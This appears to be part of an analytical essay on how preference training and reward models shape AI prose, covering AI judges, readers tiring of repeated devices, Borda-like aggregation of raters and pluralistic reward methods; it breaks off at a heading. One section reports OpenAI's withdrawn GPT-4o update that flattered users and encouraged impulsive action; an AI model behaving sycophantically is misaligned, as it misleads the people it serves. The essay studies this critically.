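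An AI judge with this taste could push a policy toward flashy prose. Developers already use AI judges in preference training, and Heilig warns that the bias could pass from one model to the next. If the judge is the rater, though, the policy has faithfully learned its rater's choices. The failure is using the judge as a proxy for people, and checking the policy against the same judge would not reveal it.

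Other studies also find that AI judges are poor substitutes for human readers, although the problem can look worse than it is. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), 678 creative professionals compared language models' marketing ideas for 100 brands. Three methods of using AI judges produced model rankings that agreed only weakly and inconsistently with the human ranking. But the professionals barely distinguished between the models, preferring the best to the worst only 61% of the time, so even a good judge would have trouble reproducing their ranking.

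*Literary Language Mashup* (2026) similarly concludes that AI cannot replace human judges of very short stories but can give a useful first opinion. It reports agreement between AI and human judges below 0.66, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the trained readers in the excerpt experiment agreed with each other even less, though on a different task, so a panel of writers might well score below 0.66 too.

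None of these studies shows that an AI judge caused the flashy style of R1 or of OpenAI's fiction model. To show that, someone would have to train two copies of one model on the same stories, with people choosing the better story for one copy and an AI judge choosing for the other, and then count the eyeball kicks in what each copy writes.

Heilig's experiment also needs a human comparison. Henry Shevlin, a researcher at the University of Cambridge who was not involved in it, told AFP that it wasn't clear to him that people are so different. Heilig's sentences offer an easy way to check, because they run from plain to nonsensical in steps. Researchers could show paid raters two neighboring versions at a time, allow them the usual half a minute, and plot how often they choose the more ornate one. A reward model fitted to the same raters' earlier choices could then score every version. If the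 raters began to prefer the plainer version at the third step while the reward kept rising until the tenth, that would be the missing over-optimization curve for literary style. If they kept choosing the more ornate version even when it became nonsensical, the preference for nonsense would come from the raters.

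## Does approval of one passage survive repeated reading?

A reader may enjoy a wise remark about grief at the end of one story and be sick of such remarks by the thirtieth. A rater who compares two openings can only report the first reaction. So even if raters accurately report their reactions to every passage and the reward model learns their choices perfectly, the trained model can still write prose that the same raters tire of.

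For a made-up example, suppose as before that raters prefer a funeral opening with a wise remark to one without 55% of the time, which makes the remark worth 0.2 points of reward. Suppose also that each remark a reader has already met makes the next one worth 0.02 points less. The eleventh is then worth nothing, and later ones make an opening worse. The starting model put a wise remark in 10% of its openings, so its reader would meet the eleventh after about 110 openings. The raters were right about the remark while it was that rare, but training with β at 0.05 raised its share to 86%, so the trained model's reader meets the eleventh after about 13.

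Raters' choices mislead in this way only if liking falls with repetition or readers mind sameness across texts. The evidence for either is patchier than complaints about AI prose suggest.

### "Rather than" in research papers

The most detailed evidence on a single overused device comes from Zamaraeva and colleagues, who found that the use of "rather than" in papers on language technology rose roughly sevenfold between 2019 and 2026. They compared 4,744 papers from 2019 with 1,821 from 2026. The share of papers containing the phrase rose from 36% to 94%, and the average 2026 paper used it eight times. One 2026 paper used it 69 times, about once every 170 words, while no 2019 paper used it more than 12 times. Many of the 2026 authors probably wrote with AI. Zamaraeva and colleagues drafted parts of their own paper with Claude, then removed ten uses of "rather than" by hand.

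Only some forms of contrast became more common. The measured rate of "X, not Y" rose about fourfold, from 0.049 to 0.201 uses per thousand words, but the true increase was probably about tenfold because most of the 2019 matches were false positives. "Instead of" and "as opposed to" both became rarer.

To find out whether readers mind, two of the authors labeled 1,000 uses of "rather than", each shown with the surrounding sentences. They did not know which paper or year a use came from, and they were told to mark it "annoying" if it annoyed them for any reason. The junior annotator, five years past a PhD, marked 11.5% of the 2026 uses and 1.6% of the 2019 ones. The senior annotator, seventeen years past a PhD, marked 8.3% of the 2026 uses and none from 2019.

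About nine uses in ten are therefore harmless to a given reader, but someone who reads a whole paper meets several. If each use has a probability p of annoying the reader, independently of the others, then a paper with k uses contains at least one annoying use with probability

> 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 0.1 and k is 8, the chance that at least one use in the paper annoys this reader is 1 − 0.9^8, or 57%.

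Zamaraeva and colleagues give lower estimates, 51% of 2026 papers for the junior annotator and 42% for the senior. They used each annotator's own rate, which would give 62% and 50% if every paper had eight uses. But the number of uses varies between papers, with a median of six. This variation lowers the estimates, because extra uses barely raise the chance of an annoying one in a paper that already has many, while papers with few uses often have no annoying ones. For example, if half of all papers had two uses and half had fourteen, the average would still be eight, but with p at 0.1 only 48% of papers would contain an annoying use.

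The figure for the senior annotator is probably still a little high, because the uses that annoyed this annotator clustered in certain papers, leaving more papers with none. Among these uses, 24 pairs shared a paper, when chance would have produced about six.

### Does the annoyance add up?

The 57% doesn't prove that comparing two responses misses a harm. Suppose a harmless use of the phrase adds 1 point for a reader and an annoying one takes away 5. If one use in ten is annoying, the average use adds 0.4 points, so eight uses make a paper 3.2 points better on average, even though at least one of them will probably annoy the reader. A rater who liked the phrase in a single response would then also be right about its effect on the whole paper.

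The comparison misleads only if the harm grows faster than the benefit. One annoying use might make a reader dislike the rest of the paper, or the reader might like the phrase a little less each time. Zamaraeva and colleagues similarly conjecture that a contrast of this kind can read as care and honesty in one response while its harm "appears only in aggregate". They leave open whether annoyance accumulates.

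The authors' own labels contain little sign that approval wears out with repetition. Neither annotator found a use of "rather than" more annoying when the displayed text contained a second one. The junior annotator felt increasingly annoyed as the task went on, but marked about the same share of uses throughout. The senior annotator's rate for 2026 uses rose from 5.6% in one batch to 10.0% in another labeled on a different day, but was flat within each batch. However, reading excerpts from different papers in random order is a poor imitation of reading one paper. The authors had also noticed their annoyance with the phrase while reviewing papers, so much of any loss of approval may have happened before the study.

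Repetition can't be the whole explanation. The annotators read uses from 2019 and 2026 mixed together, so they were equally tired of the phrase when they read each kind, yet the 2019 uses hardly ever annoyed them. Writers seem to use the phrase differently now. In the annoying uses, they tended to praise the chosen option and disparage the rejected one, as in "meaningful signals rather than artifacts". Other annoying uses were disavowals, in which writers decline to make a stronger claim about their own work, such as "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism". In a second labeled set, 11% of the 2026 uses were disavowals, compared with none of the 40 from 2019. Disavowals in that set annoyed the junior annotator 52% of the time and the senior one 21%, compared with 9% and 5% for other uses.

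Of the 66 uses that annoyed the senior annotator, only 19 also annoyed the junior one, and their overall agreement was 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Zamaraeva and colleagues think this mostly reflects real differences between the two, because each agreed more with their own earlier labels of what was annoying than with the other annotator's. If raters differ in the same way, pooling their choices will hide most of the annoyance, because each use bothers only a few raters and so makes the phrase only slightly less popular on average.

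All of these results come from two readers, both authors who expected the 2026 uses to annoy them more. A doctoral student on the team labeled another 51 uses, which aren't included in the published rates, and found 12 of 16 from 2019 annoying and 17 of 26 from 2026. That is too few to prove much, but a reader like this one would be annoyed by nearly every paper that uses the phrase more than once, whatever its year. The "one in ten" figure reflects two people's tolerance and may not apply to other readers.

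### Did raters ask for it?

In existing preference data, people seem to like the phrase "rather than" slightly. Zamaraeva and colleagues looked at which responses raters chose in four datasets, adjusting for length. With human raters, a response that contained the phrase had 1.37 times the odds of being chosen in HelpSteer2 and 1.24 times in HelpSteer3. Between two otherwise equal responses, raters would choose the one with the phrase 58% and 55% of the time, respectively. AI judges favored the phrase less, with odds ratios of 1.09 in the Tülu 3 mixture and 0.99 in UltraFeedback.

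Even this slight a preference could make a model use "rather than" habitually. In the exact solution for the policy, with β at 0.1, an odds ratio of 1.24 multiplies the odds that a response contains the phrase by nearly nine. But responses with the phrase may also be better in other ways, such as drawing more careful distinctions, and raters may have been rewarding those.

To hold the rest of the text fixed, Zamaraeva and colleagues took 424 sentences from the papers and used four open reward models to score three versions of each: the original, one without the "rather than" clause, and one with that clause replaced by another of the same length that drew no contrast. All four models scored the original above the version without the clause, but much of the difference came from having more text. In the smallest model, for example, the original clause added 0.88 points and the replacement added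 0.62. Across the models, the original beat the replacement by 0.26 to 1.13 points, which under Bradley–Terry would mean winning 56% to 76% of comparisons. With only one replacement per sentence, it's hard to know whether this advantage came from the contrast itself or from the original clause's other content.

For three of the four models, the clause raised the score more in sentences that annoyed the junior annotator than in sentences that didn't. The senior annotator's reactions showed no such pattern. If ordinary raters share the junior annotator's reaction, the reward models misjudge single sentences, and repetition doesn't explain the error. If they don't share it, the models may have learned the taste of people who were asking a chatbot for help and had no interest in reviewing papers.

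To collect responses for UltraFeedback, its creators gave each model a randomly chosen principle to follow. Models told to be honest had 1.15 times the odds of using "rather than", compared with models told to be helpful, and 1.34 times the odds of using "not X but Y". Telling models to state their level of confidence made both forms less common. Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that naming a cruder claim and rejecting it is an easy way to appear careful. If so, discouraging one phrase may just encourage another. When GPT-6-sol revised its papers after a critical review, it used "rather than" less and "X, not Y" more. However, the models in the honesty experiment date from 2023, and the effect on "rather than" was small.

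The main evidence against blaming preference training comes from Zamaraeva and colleagues, who had the small Tülu 3 model write papers from real titles and abstracts at each stage of its training. For 45 papers from 2019, the phrase appeared in three of the model-written papers after supervised fine-tuning, six after preference training and three at the end of training. For 46 papers from 2026, the counts were 11, 12 and 13, while the phrase's rate per thousand words fell by about half.

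This is a weak test, because the judge behind Tülu 3's preference data barely favored the phrase, and the counts are so small that even a doubling could go unnoticed. The GPT-4o result is harder to dismiss. OpenAI had trained the model on users' feedback and other reward signals, yet it used "rather than" no more often than authors did in 2019. The two later GPT models used it in every paper, and recent Claude models used it in nearly every one, so something in commercial training apparently changed after GPT-4o. Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect the preference data, but they also cite an essay by Eryk Salvaggio about a related habit, "it's not X, it's Y". He attributes that habit to a different training stage, in which models practice on problems with checkable answers.

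### When liking wears out

The mere-exposure effect suggests that people will come to like an overused device more, at least for a while. *Exposure and Affect* (Bornstein, 1989) reviewed the first twenty years of research on the effect. According to *Liking and Memory for Musical Stimuli as a Function of Exposure* (Szpunar, Schellenberg and Pliner, 2004), Bornstein concluded that the gains in liking often level off after about ten exposures.

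A common explanation is that repetition makes a thing feel safer, which people like, but also more boring. Liking rises until the boredom outweighs the comfort, then falls. But experimenters have had trouble producing the fall. In one experiment that Szpunar and colleagues describe, liking for reproductions of artworks rose over the first five exposures and then dropped steadily. When the same researchers switched to photographs of men and nonsense syllables, liking never dropped. Other researchers found no decline after 80 exposures.

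Attention may partly determine whether approval survives repetition. In a study by Szpunar and colleagues, students who heard music in the background while doing another task gave higher ratings to the music they had heard more often. Students who listened closely to recordings of real music liked it more at first, then less as they heard it more often. Listening closely to short, mechanical sequences of piano tones barely changed how much students liked them, even after 64 repetitions.

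If prose works the same way, people who read AI writing closely will tire of it fastest, and someone who skims a chatbot's emails may never tire of them. That would fit with trained readers judging AI writing more harshly, although they differ from general readers in many other ways too.

*Advertising Repetition* (2015), a meta-analysis, found a similar number for ads: in experiments, people's attitudes are most favorable at around ten exposures. A regular chatbot user could meet ten wise remarks in an afternoon. But these experiments repeat the same ad or tune, while a language model repeats a device in new sentences. The variety might delay boredom, or worsen it once the reader has spotted the pattern, as happened to the junior annotator, who began to notice types of "rather than" that had not stood out before.

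Readers seem to have tired of "delve", but nobody has measured this well. The participants who disliked the word in Juzek and Ward's first experiment took part only once, so nobody knows whether they had ever liked it, and exclusions left the sample well below its planned size. Zamaraeva and colleagues cite Geng and Trotta's finding that some words associated with ChatGPT later became rarer in research papers, which suggests that writers had learned to avoid them.

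A device can also lose its appeal once readers associate it with AI. Zamaraeva and colleagues asked two team members who hadn't done the main labeling to guess whether passages were by a person or an AI. They suspected AI about twice as often when a passage contained "rather than", even though they couldn't reliably tell GPT's papers from those of 2019. Raters who made their choices before the phrase was associated with AI could not have penalized a response for that reason.

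Developers could look for wear-out in data they may already have. A paid rater judges many pairs. If the developer recorded who made each judgment and in what order, it could check whether a rater who chose the umbrellas on the first day still chose them after seeing fifty. Only pairs where just one response has the umbrellas would help, and these will become rarer as training makes the umbrellas more common, because more pairs will have them in both responses.

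### Better stories that resemble each other

Even if readers don't tire of any single device, they may miss variety across a set of texts. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, had 293 people write eight-sentence stories about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. One group wrote unaided, another could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated about six stories each, without knowing that AI had helped with some of them.

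Stories by writers with access to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty than unaided ones, and 9.0% higher for usefulness, which included how publishable a story seemed. Raters also found them more enjoyable and less boring. Most of the benefit went to writers who had done poorly on a separate creativity test.

Doshi and Hauser also used a language model to turn each story into a list of numbers representing its content, and measured how close each story was to the average of the others in its group. Access to one GPT-4 idea made the stories 0.87 points more similar on a 100-point scale, and access to five made them 0.72 points more similar. These increases are 10.7% and 8.9% of the 8.1-point range among unaided stories, which is modest but unlikely to be due to chance. The writers with access to GPT-4's ideas had stayed close to them.

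The individual stories seemed more novel, but the collection became less varied. The raters had no way to notice the loss of variety, since each saw only two stories on any topic. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains by using the AI but the pool of stories narrows as more writers use it. Preference training is similar in that it also rewards one response at a time.

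The experiment doesn't show that preference training made the stories alike. All the writers who asked for help on a topic got ideas from one model with one short prompt, and a person handing out ideas from a single notebook might have had the same effect. The experiment also doesn't show that readers lost anything. Someone who read fifty of the assisted stories in a row might get bored, but might also enjoy them more than fifty unaided ones, since each is a little better. Researchers could find out by having people read whole collections, which Doshi and Hauser didn't do.

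*Designing human and generative AI collaboration* reports that when writers handed more of the creative work to AI, each story mixed more genres, with an average of 4.07 in the most AI-led group against 3.45 without AI. But the stories drew less on personal experience and more on popular genres such as fantasy, mystery and science fiction. A reader of one story might well find it richer, but across the whole set the writers had given up some of the material that no one else could have supplied.

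People can approve of text that has effects they say they don't want. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) studied 1,501 writers, who routinely preferred AI versions to their own and agreed that the AI versions reflected their views. The AI versions made readers' impressions of the writers and their opinions more uniform, and narrowed the emotional range to a more agreeable one. When asked which distortions would be acceptable, the writers welcomed an improvement in quality but objected to many of the other changes the AI had made.

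### Users who liked a flattering model

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update, from April 2025, shows how approval in a short test can mislead a developer. By OpenAI's account, the small number of users who first tried the update seemed to like it, based on measures including thumbs-up clicks, side-by-side choices and usage. Automated tests also looked good. Some expert testers, who spend a lot of time with each new model, said its behavior felt slightly off, and some worried more about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI released it anyway because the users had approved, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began to restore the old version.

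OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This explanation, from a company with access to users' clicks, is close to the idea that people who approve of one response stop approving when they see more like it.

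Still, neither of OpenAI's accounts gives figures showing that individual users liked the model less as they kept using it. The people who complained may have disliked it from the first reply and been too few in the test to affect the average. A weekend is also a short time for users to tire of it gradually, although heavy users can read a lot in two days. Some of the harm, such as encouraging people to act on impulse, could come from a single reply. OpenAI's second account also says that the update's combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. That would be a fault in the reward, and it would not depend on repeated reading.

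OpenAI could probably still settle this from its records by comparing each user's thumbs-up rate on the first and third days of the update, both for users who had it and for users who had not yet received it. If the rate fell only among users who had the update, that would mean they had tired of it. If approval outside the test group was low from the first reply, the company had tested the update on the wrong people.

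## What does one score for many raters do to distinctive writing?

Readers can disagree about an opening the first time they see it. A reward model gives each response a single score, so if some raters love the uncle's coffin and others can't stand it, fitting the model has to combine their conflicting preferences. Developers seldom choose how to do this themselves and instead rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which tends to favor writing that hardly anyone ranks low.

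### A voting rule inside the reward

In a Borda count, a candidate earns a point each time a voter ranks it above a rival, and its Borda score is its points as a share of the maximum. For a response to a prompt, the Borda score is the share of comparisons it wins against randomly drawn alternatives, averaged over raters.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to many people's pooled choices ranks responses by their Borda scores. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward that can give any response any score. Halpern and colleagues include a short proof in their June 2026 survey.

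The proof starts from the best-fitting scores. If they really are the best, moving one response's score slightly up or down can't improve the fit. With the Bradley–Terry formula, this is true only if the share of wins that the scores predict for each response equals the share it actually got:

> Borda(y) = average over opponents z of σ( r(y) − r(z) )

Every response faces the same pool of opponents, and raising a response's score always raises its predicted share of wins against that pool. So a response with a larger actual share of wins than another must have a higher score.

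Ernst Zermelo derived the same equality for tournament results in 1929, but he assumed that each player had one true strength. The theorem about raters holds without such an assumption, even if the raters have nothing in common. In that case, the reward is a count of votes rather than an estimate of something they all perceive.

Real reward models only approximate this. A neural network scores every response with the same weights, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model of this kind can score one response below another even though every rater prefers it. This can happen when few comparisons involve what makes the preferred response better. A rare stylistic virtue might be underrated for this reason, in addition to any effect of the voting rule.

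### How a favorite loses

Suppose raters compare four funeral openings. D is distinctive, like the one about the second-cheapest coffin. P is plain and pleasant, and W1 and W2 are weaker openings in the same plain style. Some raters rank D first, and the others rank it last.

| Opening | Fans' ranking | Others' ranking | Borda score with 55% fans | Borda score with 45% fans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
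| D | 1st | 4th | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| P | 2nd | 1st | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| W1 | 3rd | 2nd | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| W2 | 4th | 3rd | 0.15 | 0.18 |

When 55% of raters are fans, D beats every other opening head to head. Its Borda score is only 0.55, because fans always choose it and other raters never do. P wins two of its three comparisons among fans and all three among other raters, so its score is 0.55 × 2/3 + 0.45, or about 0.82. The reward model therefore scores P higher than D, although most raters prefer D.

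The best-fitting scores put P about 1.03 points ahead of D. From that gap, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that raters will choose P over D 74% of the time, but they actually choose it 45% of the time. More data would not correct the error, because no set of four scores can fit all of these choices. With β at 0.1, a policy that began by writing D and P equally often would end up writing P about 30,000 times as often as D.

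The decisive test for over-optimization would not detect this, because it compares a trained policy's openings with a fixed set from the starting model. If the starting model wrote all four openings equally often, a policy that always wrote P would win about three-quarters of those comparisons, exactly as the reward predicts. The test would therefore indicate that the policy had learned its raters' choices faithfully. Only a direct comparison of P with D would show that most raters preferred D, which training had nearly eliminated.

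When 45% of raters are fans, D also loses to P head to head, so it is reasonable for P to come first. But D now falls to third, below W1, which no rater ranks first.

### Does training punish divided opinion?

Suppose fans rate their enjoyment of openings D, P, W1 and W2 at 10, 6, 3 and 2 out of 10, and other readers rate theirs at 3, 6, 5 and 4. If 45% of readers are fans, D has the highest average, 0.45 × 10 + 0.55 × 3 = 6.15, and P is next with 6. The reward model ranks D third, even though readers enjoy it most on average.

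No method could tell from the comparisons alone whether D or P has the higher average. If fans enjoyed D at 9 instead of 10, its average would drop to 5.7, below P's, but every fan would still choose D, so the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this problem is general. They also give an example in which the divisive option has more than twice the average utility of its nearest rival and beats every rival head to head, but comes second on Borda score.

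In this example, D loses because the reward model counts wins, and a win counts the same however strongly the rater feels about it. A fan who would reread the coffin opening for years adds no more to its score than a rater who barely prefers it. One popular explanation for bland AI prose, that training punishes variance in ratings and so any text that divides readers loses, isn't quite right. An average ignores variance, since scores of 10 and 2 average 6, just as two scores of 6 do. A policy trained on average enjoyment would write D.

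The Borda count also ignores how strongly raters dislike a text. If the others gave D a 0 instead of a 3, its Borda score would not change. So the rule underrates a text that some people love and the rest mildly dislike, and overrates one that some people mildly prefer and the rest loathe. Although D is divisive, it still scores about as well as an average opening. It loses to P because P is near the top of everybody's list.

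Real raters are less consistent than this, and their inconsistency reveals something about how strongly they feel. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a rater who scores one text a point above another has a 73% chance of choosing it, and a four-point gap raises that chance to 98%. Stronger preferences than that can hardly change the count. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe the general effect as giving too little weight to extreme utilities. They point out that this could be good if the people with the most extreme preferences want something dangerous. Giving more weight to a reader who loves an odd funeral scene seems less dangerous.

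### The other candidates matter

P wins because of W1 and W2. Changing the other openings can change the winner even if nobody's opinion of D or P changes. If raters compared only D and P, D would have a Borda score of 0.55 and P 0.45. Suppose instead that the other two openings were near-copies of D, that every rater ranked them just below D, and that non-fans put all three at the bottom of their lists. D would then score 0.85 and P 0.45. Even if only 45% of raters were fans, D would win by 0.82 to 0.55.

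This matters because the candidates usually come from a language model, and a model with a plain house style will supply many openings like W1 and few like D. Halpern and colleagues discuss the problem under the name "clone robustness", and note that generated text is especially prone to it because a model can word the same answer in many slightly different ways. I infer from the theorem that if a developer collects new comparisons on each version of a model, the scores could favor plain prose more with every round as the candidates get plainer. This effect would work against the advantage of fresh comparisons, which should otherwise help a reward model keep up with a changing policy.

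The survey describes a remedy that gives each response less weight the more near-duplicates it has. What the remedy protects depends on how similarity between texts is measured. A measure based mainly on subject matter might treat the umbrella and coffin openings as near-duplicates, since both start a story at a funeral, while one based on style would treat them as distinct.

### Other ways to count the same votes

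A developer could combine the same raters' judgments in other ways. The table shows which opening each method would favor in the example if training fully optimized for it with no KL penalty.

| Method | With 55% fans | With 45% fans |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward (Borda) | P | P |
| Majority vote on each pair, with a large panel | D | P |
| Nash learning | D | P |
| Average enjoyment, if raters could report it | D | D |
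| Distributional reward, used cautiously | P | P |
| Egalitarian objective | P | P |
| A separate reward for each group | D for fans, P for others | D for fans, P for others |

Several of these methods would change which opening wins, but only the last produces two kinds of opening.

Many developers already have several raters judge each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues identify this practice with another voting rule, Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many rivals they beat in a majority vote. With a very large panel, D beats all three rivals and comes first when fans make up 55% of the audience, but loses to all three and comes last when they make up 45%.

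Panels are rarely that large, however. In the 55% case, if a typical panel of three randomly chosen raters judges each pair, fans will be in the majority only 57% of the time. D would then score 0.57 and P 0.81, almost the same as if the developer had kept the individual choices, so majority voting would barely help D.

Nash learning from human feedback replaces the single score with a game in which two policies each respond to the same prompt, and a model of the raters' preferences gives the probability that each response wins. The developer looks for a policy that no other policy would beat more than half the time. If one opening beats each of the others by a majority, the solution without a KL penalty is to always write that opening. That opening is D when 55% of readers are fans and P when 45% are, so in either case nearly half the readers never get the opening they like best.

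The solution mixes responses when majority preferences form a cycle. If a third of raters rank three openings A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the last third rank them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The policy should then write each opening a third of the time. Nobody seems to know how often readers' tastes in prose form such cycles.

Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced distributional reward models, which predict a range of scores for each response. They tested theirs on a dataset in which some labels mark the more helpful response and others mark the less harmful one. On prompts designed to elicit harmful responses, a standard reward model trained on this mixture scored the harmful response higher 25% of the time. Scoring each response by the bottom 1% of its predicted range reduced this to 13% with the better of two distributional versions, but lowered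 accuracy on ordinary requests by about two points.

Such caution makes sense when one group of raters objects to something dangerous. Applied to fiction, it would penalize variance in scores, which ordinary training does not do, contrary to the popular explanation. D's scores run from 3 to 10 and P's are all 6, so judging each opening by its lowest scores favors P. A developer could instead reward the highest scores, which would favor D, but no one appears to have published a test of this on prose.

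Egalitarian objectives also favor P. One of them, Nash welfare, multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them, so a low value for anyone drags down the result. Averaged this way, D scores 5.2 with 45% fans and 5.8 with 55%, while P scores 6 in both cases. Maximizing the enjoyment of the worse-off group also favors P, since fans get 6 from P but the others get only 3 from D. These objectives are meant to protect minorities from majorities, but here they lead to P for everyone because the fans are content enough with plain writing.

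### Writing for more than one kind of reader

Training a separate reward for each group does much better if the developer can tell who is reading. When 45% of readers are fans, giving them D and the others P raises average enjoyment to 7.8, compared with 6.15 for giving everyone D. The two broad types of reader that Marco and colleagues found would be a natural place to start.

If the developer can't tell who is reading, the policy could alternate between styles. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes a version of this. The method fits a small set of reward functions and weights them so that together they reproduce how raters split on each pair. In the example, two functions weighted 45 to 55 would match the data exactly if the first ranked the openings as fans do and the second ranked them as the others do. The system can then pick a policy at random, in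 proportion to these weights, each time it answers. The paper suggests that this is especially valuable for creative work such as stories.

Random alternation produces variety but little extra enjoyment. With 45% fans, readers would average 6.07, slightly less than if everyone got D. Most of the benefit of having two styles comes from matching them to readers. The system could get the full 7.8 by showing both openings and letting the reader choose, but people would then have to read two openings.

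A developer may not know which raters belong in the same group. *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding et al., 2024) describes a way to look for the groups without labels. The method starts with many random candidate reward functions and puts the recorded choices in random order. It discards the candidates that disagree with the first choice, then those that disagree with the second, and so on, skipping any choice that no remaining candidate fits. It repeats this process in new orders, making small random changes to the remaining candidates. This produces a varied set of reward functions that each fit a different compatible set of choices.

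They also point out that a distributional reward model, which predicts a range of scores for each response separately, doesn't show whether the people who love one response are the same people who love another. A developer who knew only that every distinctive chapter of a novel divides readers could not tell whether the book had a loyal audience or would annoy every reader at some point. They tested their method on grid-based games, simulated robots and the detection of harmful responses, but not on writing.

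Another option is to tell the reward model whose taste to apply. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) built more than 20,000 examples for this kind of training. The examples come in pairs with the same prompt and the same two responses, but with stated contexts that call for opposite choices. Training on them made a reward model much better at using context. The paper also found that 16 to 32 of a person's choices can be enough to infer a useful description of that person's taste. However, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the examples so that the right choice would be clear once the context was known. It is probably easier to infer that someone wants nutritional facts in an essay about pineapple on pizza than to infer how they like funerals to be described.

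### How much enjoyment could be lost?

In the example, always writing P leaves readers only slightly worse off. With 45% fans, the best single opening averages 6.15 and P averages 6, a ratio of about 1.03. With 55% fans, the ratio is 1.14. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how large this loss could get. They define a method's distortion as the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over all possible populations.

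In the paper's model, raters assign each text a utility between 0 and 1 and make noisy choices, each following a personal Bradley–Terry model. A number s (β in the paper) sets how decisive the raters are. At s = 5, a rater who values one text at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time. If each rater makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about s/2 for some population. At s = 5 the exact bound is about 2.5, so readers in the worst case would get at most about 40% of the possible enjoyment.

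Nash learning matches this limit when s is large. Without a KL constraint, the standard method's distortion is at least about s and at most proportional to s². With the constraint, its worst-case distortion can grow exponentially in s, and it has no upper limit for a given s if the two texts in each comparison are related in certain ways.

Haghtalab also co-wrote a partial defense of standard training with Oko, Ulichney and one other colleague. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* connects the loss to a mismatch between the texts raters compare and the texts the model writes before preference training. The paper analyzes a version of the standard method that limits how extreme a reward can be, and its subtitle calls the method "a decent utilitarian aligner".

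The worst case shows what the comparisons can't rule out, not what usually happens. Nobody has measured readers' enjoyment of fiction on this scale. Average utility is also a poor measure of what people find missing from homogenized prose, because a policy that writes the same good opening every time could have a distortion of 1.

### What a second comparison would reveal

Pooled choices don't show whether raters disagree with one another or are each undecided, which is the problem behind Branwen's complaint about missing rater identities. Two choices per rater can be enough to distinguish these cases. Suppose each rater chooses between D and P, then between D and W2. If tastes are fixed, as in the example, every rater will either pick D both times or reject it both times. If all raters are alike and each picks D 55% of the time by chance, only about half will be that consistent.

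Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater are enough to identify which types of rater exist and how common each is, under fairly mild assumptions about how preferences relate to features of the responses. A developer who knew this could pursue any of the objectives in the table. The time a rater takes to choose may also give some information about how strongly the rater feels.

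But collecting a second choice is useless if the training method ignores who made it. Gölz and colleagues prove that standard training and Nash learning both face the same s/2 limit, however many comparisons each rater provides, because both pool the raters' answers. A second choice also wouldn't show whether the enjoyment of fans who always pick D is 9 or 10, so the developer would have to ask them.

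### How often do raters disagree?

The example matters because raters often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined the individual judgments behind two preference datasets. It counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. By this standard, raters diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref, which has four raters per pair, and on 24% in HelpSteer2, including the pairs that its creators had discarded for disagreement.

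The researchers then read samples of these pairs and classified the likely causes of disagreement, allowing more than one per pair. Length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Aesthetic taste was a factor in 14% and 22%, including one dispute over two recipes for refried beans in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". Errors in the responses, which raters might have missed or forgiven, were a factor in 14% and 24%. These are the researchers' interpretations, since they didn't ask the raters for their reasons, but the figures suggest that not all disagreement is noise.

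Ordinary reward models treated pairs of responses that divided raters much like pairs on which raters agreed. A useful model would give two responses similar scores if raters were divided over them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this by comparing a pair on which raters strongly diverged with one on which they did not. With their standard reward models, the diverging pair had the smaller gap in scores 44% to 49% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. AI judges had the same problem. On MultiPref, one picked a winner in 74% of diverging pairs and 73% of pairs on which raters agreed.

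Some of this may follow from the voting rule. In the worked example, a perfectly fitted reward model gives P a comfortable lead over D although raters are nearly evenly split, so a better fit to the same pooled choices would not remove that lead. Models that predicted a distribution of scores did somewhat better at spotting divided pairs, at 55% to 65%, and the best of them predicted raters' choices about as accurately as standard models. These models might be good enough to flag pairs for extra raters, but they would miss many divided pairs.

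*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is best known for measuring how similar different models' answers are. The researchers collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from chatbot users, 58% of which asked for creative content. For each of 50 open-ended prompts, they had 25 people rate each of 15 responses and collected 25 judgments on each of 10 pairs of responses. Most preference datasets have only a few judgments per pair, so this one shows much more clearly how opinion divides. Raters often disagreed, and on some pairs their judgments were spread almost evenly from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other.

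They then compared people's average ratings with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four AI judges. The scores tracked human averages less closely for responses that divided people, and also for responses of similar quality. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models are poorly calibrated on such responses. They may be right, but selecting responses of similar quality leaves smaller differences to detect, so anyone's scores, including another person's, would track the averages less closely. Responses that divide people also tend to have averages near the middle of the scale, which has the same effect. Using half of the raters to predict the other half's averages on the same responses would show how much of the drop is due to the models.

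### Tests on stories

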